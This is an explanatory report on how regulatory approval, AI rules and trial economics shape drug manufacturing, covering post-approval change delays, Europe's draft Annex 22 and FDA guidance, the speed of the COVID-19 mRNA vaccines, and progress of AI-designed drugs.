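Vinther and colleagues write on behalf of the chief quality officers of 18 large drug companies, including Pfizer, Novartis and Roche. The companies counted every change that required prior approval and that a national regulator approved between 2019 and 2021, counting a change once for each regulator that approved it. They reported 146,550 approvals, or about 2,700 per company per year, and 28% of these came more than six months after the application. That share barely changed over the three years. Sixteen of the companies also gave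 figures for each of 156 countries.

| Share of approvals that took more than six months | Number of countries |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1–10% | 9 |
| 10–25% | 49 |
| 25–50% | 64 |
| 50–75% | 29 |
| 75–100% | 4 |

The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends that regulators take at most six months to review major changes to vaccines and biological medicines, and at most three months for moderate changes. The companies applied the six-month limit to both, so the study makes regulators that are slow with moderate changes look better than they should. But the six months also include the time companies spent answering questions, for which regulators are not responsible.

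The quality chiefs declare no competing interests, but they are campaigning for the right to make more low-risk changes without prior approval, which would save their employers money. They also withheld the countries' names, so readers can't check the figures against regulators' records. In an informal survey they cite, vaccine makers reported that regulators approved more than 99% of these changes. Companies may propose sound changes partly because they know that someone will check them, so the high approval rate may not mean that most of the reviews are unnecessary.

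Vinther and colleagues take the estimate of three to five years from a 2016 article in *BioProcess International*, not from the 146,550 approvals. Deavin, Adam and colleagues (2022), who also work in the industry, take it from the same article in *Path Forward to Optimise Post-approval Change Management and Facilitate Continuous Supply*. Lamm, Nosal and Rees (2026), in *Harmonizing Regulatory Frameworks for Pharmaceutical Innovation*, give an estimate of more than five years. The International Coalition of Medicines Regulatory Authorities also accepts, in a report on joint reviews (ICMRA (2025)), that a single change may take several years to reach every market.

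### Why the slowest regulator sets the date

Although 72% of approvals arrive within six months, the company needs approval from every regulator to finish a change. If each of 60 regulators had an independent 72% chance of approving within six months, the chance that all of them did so would be 0.72⁶⁰, or about three in a billion.

The true chance is higher because the decisions are not independent. Regulators review the same change with largely the same data, so many of them tend to decide quickly on a simple change and slowly on a difficult one. Some regulators also wait for another to decide before they begin. The 72% is an average over countries that perform very differently.

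The chance that all 60 regulators finish on time can't be higher than the chance that the slowest one does, however closely their decisions are linked. In 33 of the 156 countries, more than half of the approvals took over six months. A company that needs approval from any of those 33 has less than a 50% chance of finishing a typical change within six months, even if every other regulator is always on time.

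Vinther and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a manufacturing change that needs approval in 60 countries. Within six months 35 approve it, ten more do so by the end of the first year and eight in the second year, and the last seven take up to five years. The company therefore has to make both versions for three years after 53 countries have approved the change. If the last seven took two years instead of five, the company could drop the old version three years sooner. Faster reviews in the other 53 countries would not let it drop the old version any sooner.

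The date of the last approval can also overstate the delay. In the example, the company can use the change in 35 countries after six months, and those countries may buy most of the product if they include the United States and the European Union. A company that wants more capacity therefore gets much of the benefit early, but one that wants lower costs may not, because it has to keep the old production line running for the remaining countries. Suppose the new process would save $15 million a year at full volume, and running two lines instead of one costs an extra $10 million a year. With 80% of the volume switched, the company saves $12 million and spends $10 million, so it gains only $2 million a year until the last regulator approves.

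Lamm and colleagues note that the cost of running two technologies during the wait can make a new one unaffordable for generic drug makers. This may be another reason these companies have been slow to adopt continuous production.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies write common technical guidelines, has been trying to speed up these changes for two decades. Under its 2008 guideline, Q10, companies that could show they managed quality well might need prior approval for fewer changes. In 2014 ICH acknowledged that companies had not gained this flexibility and began work on another guideline, Q12, which it completed in 2019.

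Deavin and colleagues consider the post-approval change management protocol the most immediately useful tool in Q12. A company submits a plan describing the change it wants to make, the tests it will run and the results that would show the product is unaffected. After the regulator reviews the plan, the company makes the change, runs the tests and reports the results, usually by a quicker route than a full application. The regulator still reviews the change, but can do much of the review while the company is building the factory or installing the equipment.

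A protocol helps only where national rules provide for one. Joos said that many countries have no route for companies to make a change and report it afterwards. At the same conference, Isabelle Colmagne-Poulard of Merck presented a comparison of 21 countries' rules with WHO's guideline on biological medicines. The comparison covered how countries classify changes, what data they ask for and how long they allow for approval. In Asia-Pacific countries, 76% of the results matched the guideline on at most one of these three points, compared with 62% in the Middle East and Africa and 58% in Latin America. Rules on changing factories matched least, which is a problem for anyone introducing new production technology. However, all 21 countries had official time limits and sorted changes by risk.

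### Relying on another country's review

Reliance means that one regulator uses another's assessment instead of repeating the work. Between July 2022 and May 2024, ICMRA tested a more ambitious arrangement, in which several regulators assessed the same application together. Companies proposed fourteen applications, and the regulators completed reviews of five, including some for cancer drugs. They met the agreed 120-day timetable every time and issued their approvals on the same day or within a few days of each other. They also agreed on 88% of the technical questions to put to companies, and ICMRA estimates that the companies received 25% fewer questions than they would have from separate reviews.

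This shows that regulators can agree quickly, but not that the method would speed up the slowest part of the process. Only two to five regulators fully assessed each application, and these were well-funded agencies such as the FDA, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and their Japanese counterpart. They assessed protocols for future changes, so the companies still had to submit results later. Assessors estimated that a joint review took about twice as much work as an ordinary one. Some of the extra work came from unfamiliar procedures and poor file-sharing software, and should shrink with practice. Still, a method that adds work is hard to extend to regulators who are slow because they have too few staff.

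Sanofi's pilot is closer to what those regulators need. The company persuaded 21 national regulators to consider a single application to change how a vaccine is filled and packaged, along with the Canadian regulator's assessment, and to decide within six months. Roche, Amgen and AstraZeneca have run similar pilots. If regulators did this routinely, the last few approvals could arrive years earlier. But each pilot covers particular products and depends on regulators volunteering, so companies cannot yet rely on this process when planning a factory.

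### Why retraining an AI model is a manufacturing change

Drug companies must use documented tests to validate their computer programs as well as their processes. This is fairly simple for ordinary software, whose rules stay the same until someone rewrites them. A machine-learning model gets its rules from data, and new data can change them.

*Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), by the industry's international trade body, IFPMA, gives the inspection of injectable drugs as an example. Some countries require companies to inspect every filled container for defects. Conventional image software rejects many good containers, which staff must check again by hand. A model trained on pictures of good and bad containers can make fewer of these mistakes.

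If the company locks the model after training, the same picture always gets the same result, and the validation tests still apply to the model in use. A model that keeps learning during production may soon behave differently from the version that passed the tests. According to IFPMA, most current models in drug manufacturing are locked.

A locked model can still become less accurate when the factory changes. For example, a new lamp or a different glass supplier can make the pictures unlike those in the training data. If accuracy falls, the company has to retrain the model and validate it again.

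A company that retrains a model may also have to ask regulators if it described the model in the drug's licence, because retraining may then count as a post-approval change. If the company manages the model only under its own quality system, inspectors can look at the records when they visit. IFPMA regards the boundary between these cases as a central question that regulators have yet to settle. If each retraining needed approval worldwide and that took four years, a company that retrained a model annually would always have about four versions under review.

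IFPMA suggests change management protocols could help here too. A company would agree with regulators on how it will retrain a model and what score the new version must reach, and could then update the model without a new full application each time. The FDA already accepts such plans for AI in medical devices and issued final guidance on them in August 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*). Drug companies would need many countries to accept the same plan.

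### What Europe's draft rules require

The most specific rules so far are in *Annex 22*, a proposed addition to the European Union's GMP guidelines. The European Commission and PIC/S put the draft out for consultation in July 2025. PIC/S is a scheme through which inspectorates from many countries align their standards, so countries outside Europe may also adopt the text.

It covers models in "critical" uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data reliability. For these uses it permits only locked models that always give the same output for the same input, which rules out models that learn during use and all generative AI, including large language models. In less critical work, companies may use generative AI if a qualified person takes responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

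A company with a permitted model must first describe the model's task and all the kinds of input it may receive, including rare ones. The company must then set a pass mark at least as high as the performance of the process the model will replace. This requires measuring how well people do the job today, which many companies may never have done carefully. The test data must be separate from the training data, and the people who train the model should not have had access to the test data. Staff must also check which features of the data led to the model's decisions, in case it is relying on something irrelevant.

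The test can require a lot of vials. Suppose human inspectors catch 90% of cracked vials. A model that was only as good as they are would catch 29 out of 29 less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ is 0.047), so a perfect score is reasonable evidence that the model is better. If the model misses one, the company needs 46 cracked vials for equally strong evidence. If one vial in 10,000 is cracked, finding 29 means searching about 290,000 vials, and the company also needs enough examples of every other important defect. It can use defective vials saved from earlier production, but generally not ones it used to train the model.

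Once the model is in use, the company must consider retesting it whenever the model, the surrounding equipment or the process changes, and must justify any decision not to. The company must also monitor whether incoming data still resemble the data used to test the model.

Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* describes a case in which human approval alone was not enough to catch an AI tool's error. Compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari advised a European company that used the tool to rate the seriousness of production incidents. Quality staff saw only one rating at a time, and they approved every rating because each looked plausible. But a review of several months of ratings found that incidents at one site never scored above medium, although some should have been high. The company had trained the tool at a factory that made sterile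 products and then used it at a packaging site, where reports did not contain the words it had learned to associate with danger. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

IFPMA considers the draft too restrictive, and at a meeting in February 2026 industry associations asked the EMA to allow generative AI in critical uses where companies can show that they control the risk. The request has some merit. The draft excludes language models partly because their answers to the same question can vary, but companies can reduce that variation by turning off random word selection. A language model that passes a demanding test might then be safer than a tired inspector. But language models accept almost any text, so listing and testing every kind of input is much harder for them than for a camera that inspects vials.

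### How the American approach differs

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (draft, January 2025) applies to AI that produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, including in manufacturing, and does not exclude any type of model. It only makes recommendations, whereas IFPMA points out that the European annexes have the force of regulation.

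The FDA proposes seven steps. A company states the question it wants to answer, defines what the model will do and assesses the risk. It then writes a plan for testing the model, carries it out, records the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that purpose. The higher the risk, the more evidence the company should collect. According to the Digital Medicine Society, risk depends on both how much a decision relies on the model compared with other evidence and how serious a wrong decision would be.

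Suppose a camera and a model estimate how full each vial is. If staff also measure a sample from every lot, the model's mistakes are less likely to reach patients, so the company needs less evidence than if it relied on the model alone. The company can therefore start by using the model as an extra check and collect data before giving it a larger role. The disadvantage of this approach is that nobody knows exactly how much evidence will satisfy a reviewer, whereas a flat exclusion is clear.

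### Where the rules stood in late 2026

Neither document was final. Annex 22 drew about 1,300 comments, and in February 2026 the EMA expected to publish the final version by the end of the year (EMA (2026)). By June it had moved the date to early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026). It also held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July to hear from experts, because responses to the consultation had suggested support for allowing generative AI in drug manufacturing. The agency was still considering what to do about those responses, according to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop*. Pharmaceutical Online confirmed on 4 November that the annex was still a draft and its wording could change.

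The official listing of the FDA document also still labels it a draft. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) reported in July that senior staff changes had made it uncertain how quickly the agency would carry out its AI plans. The two agencies published ten joint principles for AI in drug development in January 2026, but IFPMA notes that these do not specifically address manufacturing.

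Existing GMP rules apply in the meantime. In April 2026 the FDA sent a manufacturer a warning letter with a separate section on inappropriate use of AI, according to the software vendor Scilife. The European rules on computer systems date from 2011, before machine learning in drug factories got much attention. A cautious company could reasonably put off a critical use until it knows whether the final annex will permit it. But the drafts cannot explain why companies used models so little before 2025.

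### How much AI drug factories use

The best count covers a wider category, process models, which predict how material or equipment will behave. FDA staff found that at least 15 approved applications, from eight companies, used these models between 2012 and 2025, according to *FDA review details use of manufacturing process models in drug applications* (Eglovitch, 2026). Ajaz Hussain, a former FDA official, told Eglovitch that this was progress but "still an outlier".

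Eleven of the 15 applications were for continuous manufacturing. Continuous lines need process models to trace faulty material, so the slow spread of continuous manufacturing has also held back the use of these models. Many process models are not AI in the usual sense. One of the batch applications, for example, used a statistical model that interprets scattered laser light to monitor and control a tank of living cells. So the number of approved applications that use machine learning to control production is probably below 15.

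The models do not seem to have delayed approval. The FDA approved 12 of the 15 applications early, an average of 20 days before the target date, and the other three were late for unrelated reasons. But the review covers only successful applications, so it cannot show how often a model caused an application to fail or a company to give up. The number of applications with models may not rise much soon. By December 2025, the FDA's Emerging Technology Program had accepted only nine modelling and AI projects, compared with the 27 projects for new types of production equipment and steps that Van Arnum reports.

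The evidence on how AI affects a factory's results is even weaker. IFPMA lists shorter production cycles, fewer false rejects and faster product release among the benefits, but gives no before-and-after figures for any plant. The FDA's count covers approvals, not costs or yields. The evidence here therefore includes no well-documented case of AI changing a drug factory's production costs, share of usable product or release time, let alone the company's business model.

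Companies can use AI in other parts of the factory without asking a regulator first. The FDA's draft does not cover uses such as allocating resources and managing internal work, as long as they do not affect patients, drug quality or the reliability of studies. IFPMA likewise distinguishes a computer model of a process that helps staff plan production runs from one that controls the process. Predictive maintenance, which uses sensor data to estimate when a machine will fail, often counts as planning too. In a survey cited by European Pharmaceutical Review, 65% of respondents planned to invest in AI for predictive maintenance within twelve months, though this figure does not show how many use it.

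The exemption depends on how the company uses the model's predictions. Using a model to decide when to replace a pump early poses little risk to patients. If the company uses the same model to justify servicing a sterile filling machine less often, a wrong prediction could lead to contamination of the product, so the company would have to validate the model for that purpose. For low-risk uses, a drug company does not face the three-to-five-year wait for global approval, and its obstacles are much the same as any other manufacturer's.

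## The COVID-19 mRNA vaccines as a fast case

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and in December the FDA authorised two vaccines against it for emergency use. Both used messenger RNA (mRNA), although no mRNA drug or vaccine had been licensed before the pandemic, according to *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials*. Eleven months is far less than five to ten years, and even ten years is considered optimistic in this industry. But the eleven months cover only the last part of the work, and the companies had help they would not get with an ordinary product.

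Cells use mRNA as instructions for making proteins. The vaccines carry instructions for the spike, the protein the coronavirus uses to enter cells. A vaccinated person's cells make the spike, which triggers an immune response, so the body can respond faster if it later encounters the virus. A company can target another virus by changing the mRNA sequence, without having to grow the virus.

### From sequence to authorisation

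Moderna, an American company that had never sold a product, developed its vaccine with the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). They had the vaccine's sequence by mid-January, according to *Perspectives on RNA Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19*, and began testing it in people on 16 March, according to *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines*. On 29 April, the German company BioNTech and its partner Pfizer began a study that combined all three clinical phases, according to *Vaccine Development against COVID-19*.

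The figures below for Pfizer and BioNTech's large trial come from *From Bench to the Clinic* and *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic*. Those for Moderna's come from *COVID-19*, a review of variants and vaccines. The authorisation dates are from *Shooting at a Moving Target*.

| | Pfizer–BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the large trial | July 2020 | July 2020 |
| Volunteers | 43,548 | 30,420 |
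| COVID-19 cases in the vaccine group | 8 | 11 |
| COVID-19 cases in the placebo group | 162 | 185 |
| Efficacy | 95% | 94% |
| US emergency authorisation | 11 December 2020 | 18 December 2020 |

Efficacy is the share of expected cases that a vaccine prevents. When the two groups are equal in size, it is one minus the ratio of cases, so for Pfizer and BioNTech it is 1 − 8/162, or 95%, with a margin of error from 90.3% to 97.6%. With the same 170 cases, a vaccine with 50% efficacy would have had a margin of roughly 30% to 65%, and regulators would have found it much harder to decide quickly. This could easily have happened, since CureVac's mRNA vaccine had an efficacy of only 48.2% in a large trial, according to *Viral vector and nucleic acid vaccines against COVID-19*.

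### How the companies saved time

Vaccine companies usually finish one step before starting the next, partly because each phase of testing costs more than the last and they want to know whether it is worth paying for. In 2020 they overlapped these steps, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit of the American vaccine programme. One company took three weeks to review its Phase 2 data before moving to Phase 3, which would normally have taken six months. Every company that had started Phase 3 by January 2021 did so before completing Phase 1.

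At least three of the six companies in the programme also began testing in people before finishing certain animal studies. They ran these studies alongside the human trials or relied on data from earlier vaccines of the same type. One company already had more than ten animal safety studies of vaccines of that type.

Widespread infection during the pandemic shortened the trials, because researchers could not calculate efficacy until enough volunteers had fallen ill. Fewer than 1% of the placebo group in Pfizer and BioNTech's trial fell ill, but the trial was large enough for this to be sufficient after a typical follow-up of about two months. If infections had been a tenth as common, the researchers would have had to follow the same people for about 20 months or recruit about ten times as many.

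Companies also made vaccine in large quantities before they knew whether it worked. Operation Warp Speed, which the US health and defence departments launched in May 2020, took on much of the financial risk. It backed six vaccines of three types in case one type failed, and the departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of the year. Pfizer took no US government money for development, but the government's advance order removed the risk of making a vaccine that nobody would buy.

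Building production early is usually a bad bet for a company. Suppose it costs $1 billion, all of which is lost if the vaccine fails, and the vaccine has a 30% chance of success. The expected loss is $700 million, so to break even, the company would need an earlier launch to be worth more than $2.3 billion if the vaccine succeeds, or almost $390 million a month for a launch six months sooner. In its analysis of continuous manufacturing, the FDA valued an earlier launch of an ordinary drug at about $45 million a month. A government can still take the bet, because shortening a pandemic by a month is worth far more to the public than to the manufacturer.

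Money could not remove every delay. Officials arranged visas for foreign technicians, gave priority to 18 supply contracts and requested 16 military staff to check quality at two plants. Even so, one factory waited four to twelve weeks for materials that used to arrive within a week. The programme's goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021, but by the end of that month companies had released only 63.7 million.

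Regulators also saved time by using rolling reviews, in which a company submits results as they become available and the regulator starts work before the application is complete. British and European regulators reviewed the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine this way, and Britain authorised it on 2 December, nine days before the United States.

### What they kept, and what speed cost

All six companies did animal studies, and all tested their vaccines on a small number of people before starting large trials. Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna also had to show that their factories met GMP rules and could make consistent lots. Pfizer and BioNTech ran their large trial at 152 sites, about four times the median that El Emam and colleagues found in company-run trials in 2006–07.

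The FDA reduced the evidence it required mainly by accepting shorter follow-up. It authorised the vaccines after a median of two months of safety monitoring, whereas an application for a full licence typically includes at least six. The agency reasoned that most side effects appear within six weeks of vaccination. Pfizer and BioNTech received a full licence in August 2021, 19 months after scientists published the virus's sequence.

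Speed also left some questions unanswered. One company told GAO that it had no time to find the lowest effective dose, so it chose one that was likely to work and accepted that it might use more vaccine than necessary, which matters when doses are scarce. Once the vaccines were authorised, volunteers in the placebo groups could also get them. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* points out that this made a long-term blinded comparison impossible.

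### The decades before 2020

Researchers first successfully vaccinated animals with mRNA in 1993, according to *COVID-19*. The mRNA, enclosed in tiny fatty capsules, carried instructions for making an influenza protein. Researchers then had to deal with two problems that kept mRNA out of medicine for decades.

The first problem was that the body treats foreign mRNA as a sign of infection and attacks it. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported that changing one of mRNA's building blocks greatly weakened this reaction, work that won them a Nobel Prize in 2023. Moderna, Pfizer and BioNTech used a later version of this change, which also helps cells make more protein. CureVac used unmodified mRNA, which may be one reason for its vaccine's poor result, though it also gave a lower dose and faced newer variants.

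The other problem was delivery, because enzymes quickly destroy bare mRNA and little of it gets into cells. Lipid nanoparticles, an improved kind of fatty capsule, protect the mRNA and carry it into the cell.

Researchers already knew from work on two earlier coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, that a vaccine should target the spike protein, and they had learned how to hold that protein in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell. Moderna and NIAID could therefore choose a design within days, which they could not have done for a virus if nobody knew which part of it to target.

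| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First successful mRNA vaccine in animals, 1993 | First emergency authorisation, December 2020 | 27 years |
| Moderna's founding, 2010 | Its first authorised product, December 2020 | 10 years |
| Publication of the virus's sequence, January 2020 | First emergency authorisation, December 2020 | 11 months |
| Moderna's first authorised product, December 2020 | Its first approved vaccine for another disease, May 2024 | 3.5 years |

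"Eleven months" and "nearly thirty years" are both correct, but they count from different starting points. The longer figure applies to an investor who asked in 1993 when mRNA would produce a marketable vaccine, and the shorter one to a health minister who asked in January 2020 how soon there might be a vaccine. Anyone who uses the eleven months to forecast how soon a new technology will produce its first medicine is assuming that decades of research have already been done.

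### Moderna and BioNTech since the pandemic

Pfizer already sold vaccines, so its COVID-19 vaccine brought in a great deal of money without changing its business model. Moderna went from having no products to sell to supplying governments around the world. Its revenue rose from about $60 million in 2019 to about $19 billion in 2022, then fell by about 90% over the next three years as demand for COVID-19 vaccines dropped. Quarterly figures from Moderna (2026), AP's *Moderna* (2025) and Earnings Whispers add up to about $1.9 billion for 2025.

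Moderna lost $2.1 billion in the first half of 2026, including a $0.9 billion charge for a legal settlement. In the third quarter, it made a profit of $0.2 billion on revenue of $1.3 billion (Moderna's third-quarter results, 2026). This was its first quarterly profit since 2024, according to El Español's *Moderna logra su primer beneficio trimestral desde 2024 y eleva previsiones* (2026). The company now expects revenue to grow by 15–25% in 2026, to between $2.2 billion and $2.4 billion. Vaccine sales are concentrated in the autumn, so one good third quarter does not mean the business is profitable all year.

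By July 2026 Moderna had four approved products: two COVID-19 vaccines, one vaccine against the lung infection RSV, and a combined flu and COVID-19 vaccine approved in the European Union. It also earns money by keeping manufacturing capacity ready, and supplies Britain under a long-term government partnership. This business is steadier than selling doses in an emergency, but so far much smaller.

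BioNTech's revenue has fallen just as far, from about €19 billion in 2021 to a forecast of €1.7–1.9 billion for 2026. It made a profit of €184.5 million in the third quarter, but trend.at's *BioNTech kehrt in die Gewinnzone zurück* (2026) attributes the improvement mainly to the absence of the previous year's large legal costs. The company is using its pandemic earnings to become a cancer drug maker, its founders' original aim, and wants a broader business by 2030. The founders, Ugur Sahin and Özlem Türeci, are about to leave, according to dpa-AFX's *Biontech mal wieder mit Plus* (2026).

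Both companies developed their first product very quickly, but they are taking much longer to build a business that doesn't depend on it. If BioNTech meets its target, doing so will have taken about ten years from its first authorised vaccine.

### Whether the speed can be repeated

Companies have also made small changes to the vaccines quickly. At the end of June 2022 the FDA asked for boosters that matched newer variants of the virus, and it authorised them two months later. It relied partly on animal data and on human trials of similar boosters, because the companies had changed only the mRNA sequence of a familiar product. By contrast, makers of older medicines often wait years for regulators around the world to accept a new factory.

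New vaccines have taken much longer. Moderna began testing its seasonal flu vaccine in people in July 2021. *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna's flu vaccine* (Alvarado, 2026) reports that the FDA refused to review the application early in 2026, and that after it reversed that decision, its staff found shortcomings in the data. An advisory panel then backed the vaccine unanimously, and the FDA set 5 August 2026 as its target date for a decision. That is five years after the first human test, compared with nine months for Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, which uses the same technology.

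Other mRNA vaccines have done worse in trials. Moderna's vaccine against cytomegalovirus, a common virus that can harm unborn babies, missed the main goal of its trial, according to Webull's *Moderna (MRNA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. Its norovirus vaccine did not meet the criteria for early success in Phase 3, so the company is preparing to enrol more people.

Cancer treatments take longer to test because researchers must wait to see whether tumours return. Moderna and Merck are developing one that uses mRNA to direct the immune system against a patient's own tumour. In a mid-stage melanoma trial, patients who received it with Merck's drug Keytruda had a 49% lower risk of recurrence or death over five years than patients on Keytruda alone. Producing the treatment more quickly would not have shortened the five years of follow-up needed for that result.

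These projects show that mRNA technology does not produce such speed by itself. They don't rule out another fast vaccine, because none of them had emergency funding or an emergency timetable.

Some of the gains will probably last. Reviewing data in three weeks instead of six months requires staff and attention more than new science, and companies can reuse safety data from earlier mRNA vaccines. They also have factories now, whereas in 2020 they had to find or build much of their capacity. But a company has little reason to pay for production before it has results unless someone guarantees demand, and money can't make volunteers in an ordinary trial fall ill sooner. Public funding and high infection rates could both return in a new pandemic, but neither is likely for a routine vaccine.

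US federal support for pandemic preparedness has weakened. In August 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. ended nearly $500 million of federal funding for mRNA vaccine research. He argued that these vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections and that the money should go to types that stay more effective as viruses mutate. In *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, Syra Madad calls the decision a dangerous reversal that puts millions of lives at risk. NIAID, which helped design Moderna's vaccine, has also told staff to remove references to pandemic preparedness from its website, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*.

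Kennedy is right that protection against infection fades as the virus changes, but the 2020 trials show that an mRNA vaccine can work very well against the strain it matches, which matters most at the start of a pandemic. The $500 million is small compared with the $13 billion that the government committed in 2020. A future government could find such a sum again within weeks, but it could not complete years of research on an unfamiliar virus in that time.

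## Drugs designed with AI

Moderna and NIAID designed their COVID-19 vaccine within days, and testing and production took almost all of the next eleven months. AI could speed up the design of ordinary drugs too, but those take much longer to test, and most fail. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, Axios, 2026) reports that venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade. By October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (IntuitionLabs, 2026). The first full approval may come in March 2027, depending on what counts as an AI drug.

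### How long a drug takes and how often it fails

A drug company first chooses a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. Its chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, improve it over several rounds, and test it in cells and animals. Developing a candidate usually takes three to four years, according to The Next Web (2026).

OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) puts clinical development of innovative drugs at a median of 8.3 years and FDA review at 9.9 months, down from 26.6 months in 1992. Adding about four years of early research gives a total of roughly 13 years, within OpenAI's range of 12 to 15. The average length of trials rose from 83.1 months in 2008–13 to 89.8 months in 2014–18.

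OpenAI also reports that 7.9% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 win approval. The figure comes from a study by the trade group BIO and the data company Citeline, which followed 9,704 development programmes at 1,779 companies between 2011 and 2020. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), an update for Citeline, found that the rate had dropped to 6.7% for 2014–23.

| Step | Share that succeed, 2014–23 | Left from 100 that entered Phase 1 |
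|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 47.3% | 47.3 |
| Phase 2 | 28.0% | 13.2 |
| Phase 3 | 55.0% | 7.3 |
| Regulator's review | 91.8% | 6.7 |

A programme here means one drug for one disease, so a drug in trials for three diseases counts three times. The chance that a drug is approved for at least one disease is therefore higher than 6.7%. Part of the decline is due to cancer drugs, which make up a growing share of programmes and succeed only 4.7% of the time.

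### Why better targets matter more than faster design

If AI halved the four years of early research, the 13-year path to approval would take 11 years, which is 15% shorter. But at a success rate of 7.9%, a company would still have to put an average of 12.7 candidates into Phase 1 for each approval (1/0.079). If AI doubled the success rate instead, the company would need only 6.3. OpenAI puts the cost of an approved drug at about $2.6 billion, and much of that pays for the drugs that failed.

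Drugs are most likely to fail in Phase 2, which is usually the first test of whether acting on the target helps patients. A molecule can bind to its target perfectly and still fail because the target matters less to the disease than researchers thought. Faster design only lets the company find this out sooner. To double the overall success rate by improving Phase 2 alone, companies would have to raise the success rate there from 28% to 56%, about the current rate in Phase 3.

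In *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a group led by Andreas Bender modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success at each stage, and also found that success around Phase 2 had the greatest effect. One of the group, David Shaywitz, writes in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) that so much AI work nevertheless goes into finding molecules that bind to a target because researchers have plenty of data on binding and can check predictions quickly. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from decades of laboratory measurements. Nobody has a comparable collection of data on why drugs fail in patients, and results from one type of cell or one laboratory often do not carry over to another.

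Faster design could still raise the success rate indirectly. Novo Nordisk told Reuters that AI had cut the rounds of designing, making and testing a molecule from about eight to three, and the length of each round from eight weeks to four. This shortens the work from about 64 weeks to 12, saving about a year. The company could use that year to work on several targets instead of one. But this helps only if it can tell good targets from bad ones before Phase 2, and the data needed to do that are scarce.

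The value of a saved year also depends on the stage of development at which it is saved. Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Andrew Galler told PharmaVoice that AI could shorten development by six to 18 months and so give a drug longer on the market under patent. This is true of time saved in trials, because a company usually applies for a patent once it has found the molecule. Time saved before the application brings the same years of protected sales forward without adding to them.

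### What counts as an AI drug

In March 2026 researchers counted 129 AI-enabled candidates in clinical testing at 69 companies, according to a Reuters article also published by Ya Libnan as *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026). IntuitionLabs cites another count of more than 173 programmes. AI drugs are hard to count partly because the term covers drugs for which software did quite different jobs.

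| Drug and company | What the software did | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Helped design a molecule for a known target | FDA decision due in mid-March 2027 |
| Intismeran (Moderna and Merck) | Chooses tumour targets for each patient | Phase 3 trial met its goals |
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Chose the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3 in China |
| Garutadustat (Insilico Medicine) | Picked out the candidate in a 12-month analysis | Phase 2 in China |
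| REC-4881 (Recursion) | Found a new use for another company's molecule | Phase 1b/2, due to finish in 2027 |

Among drugs for which AI chose the target and designed the molecule, rentosertib is the furthest along, and it is unlikely to reach the market before 2029. Zasocitinib could get there two years earlier, but some people would call its design computational chemistry rather than AI, because Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it with Schrödinger software that relies heavily on physics equations to calculate how tightly a molecule binds. For intismeran, the cancer treatment from the previous section, software makes a new choice for every patient. pharmaphorum's *The Claude effect* mentions a recent FDA approval of intismeran, which appears to be a mistaken reference to its Phase 3 result.

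The loosest definition would include any drug whose maker used AI at any point in developing it. An AstraZeneca executive told Reuters that the company now uses AI in every part of discovery and development. Under this definition, nearly every new drug will soon count as an AI drug, so we will learn very little from the first approval of one.

### What the trials have found

The most encouraging statistic comes from a 2024 study by Jayatunga and colleagues. According to Dubach, a blogger who covers the industry, the study found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in Phase 1, compared with 40–65% historically. If 85% succeeded in Phase 1 and the later success rates stayed at Citeline's figures, 12% would win approval, nearly double the current rate.

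The success rates in later phases probably would not stay the same. "Success" in Phase 1 means the company moved the drug to Phase 2, and companies have become stricter about this. Chancellor finds that the Phase 1 success rate was over 75% in 2006–08 and had fallen below 40% by 2021–23, partly because companies now look for early signs that a drug works and drop the weak ones. A start-up with one or two candidates and impatient investors has good reason to continue to Phase 2. AI drugs may therefore be safer, or their makers may be postponing failures to Phase 2. The study could not determine which, because 67 of the 75 molecules that had entered trials by late 2023 were still in trials. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, notes that the advantage may not last beyond Phase 1.

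Rentosertib is the best test so far of whether AI can choose a drug target. Insilico used AI to link the protein TNIK to idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that stiffens the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. The company took 18 months to nominate a candidate and less than 30 months to reach Phase 1.

In Phase 2a, researchers randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. They were mainly checking safety, but they also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. That volume rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the group that took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group.

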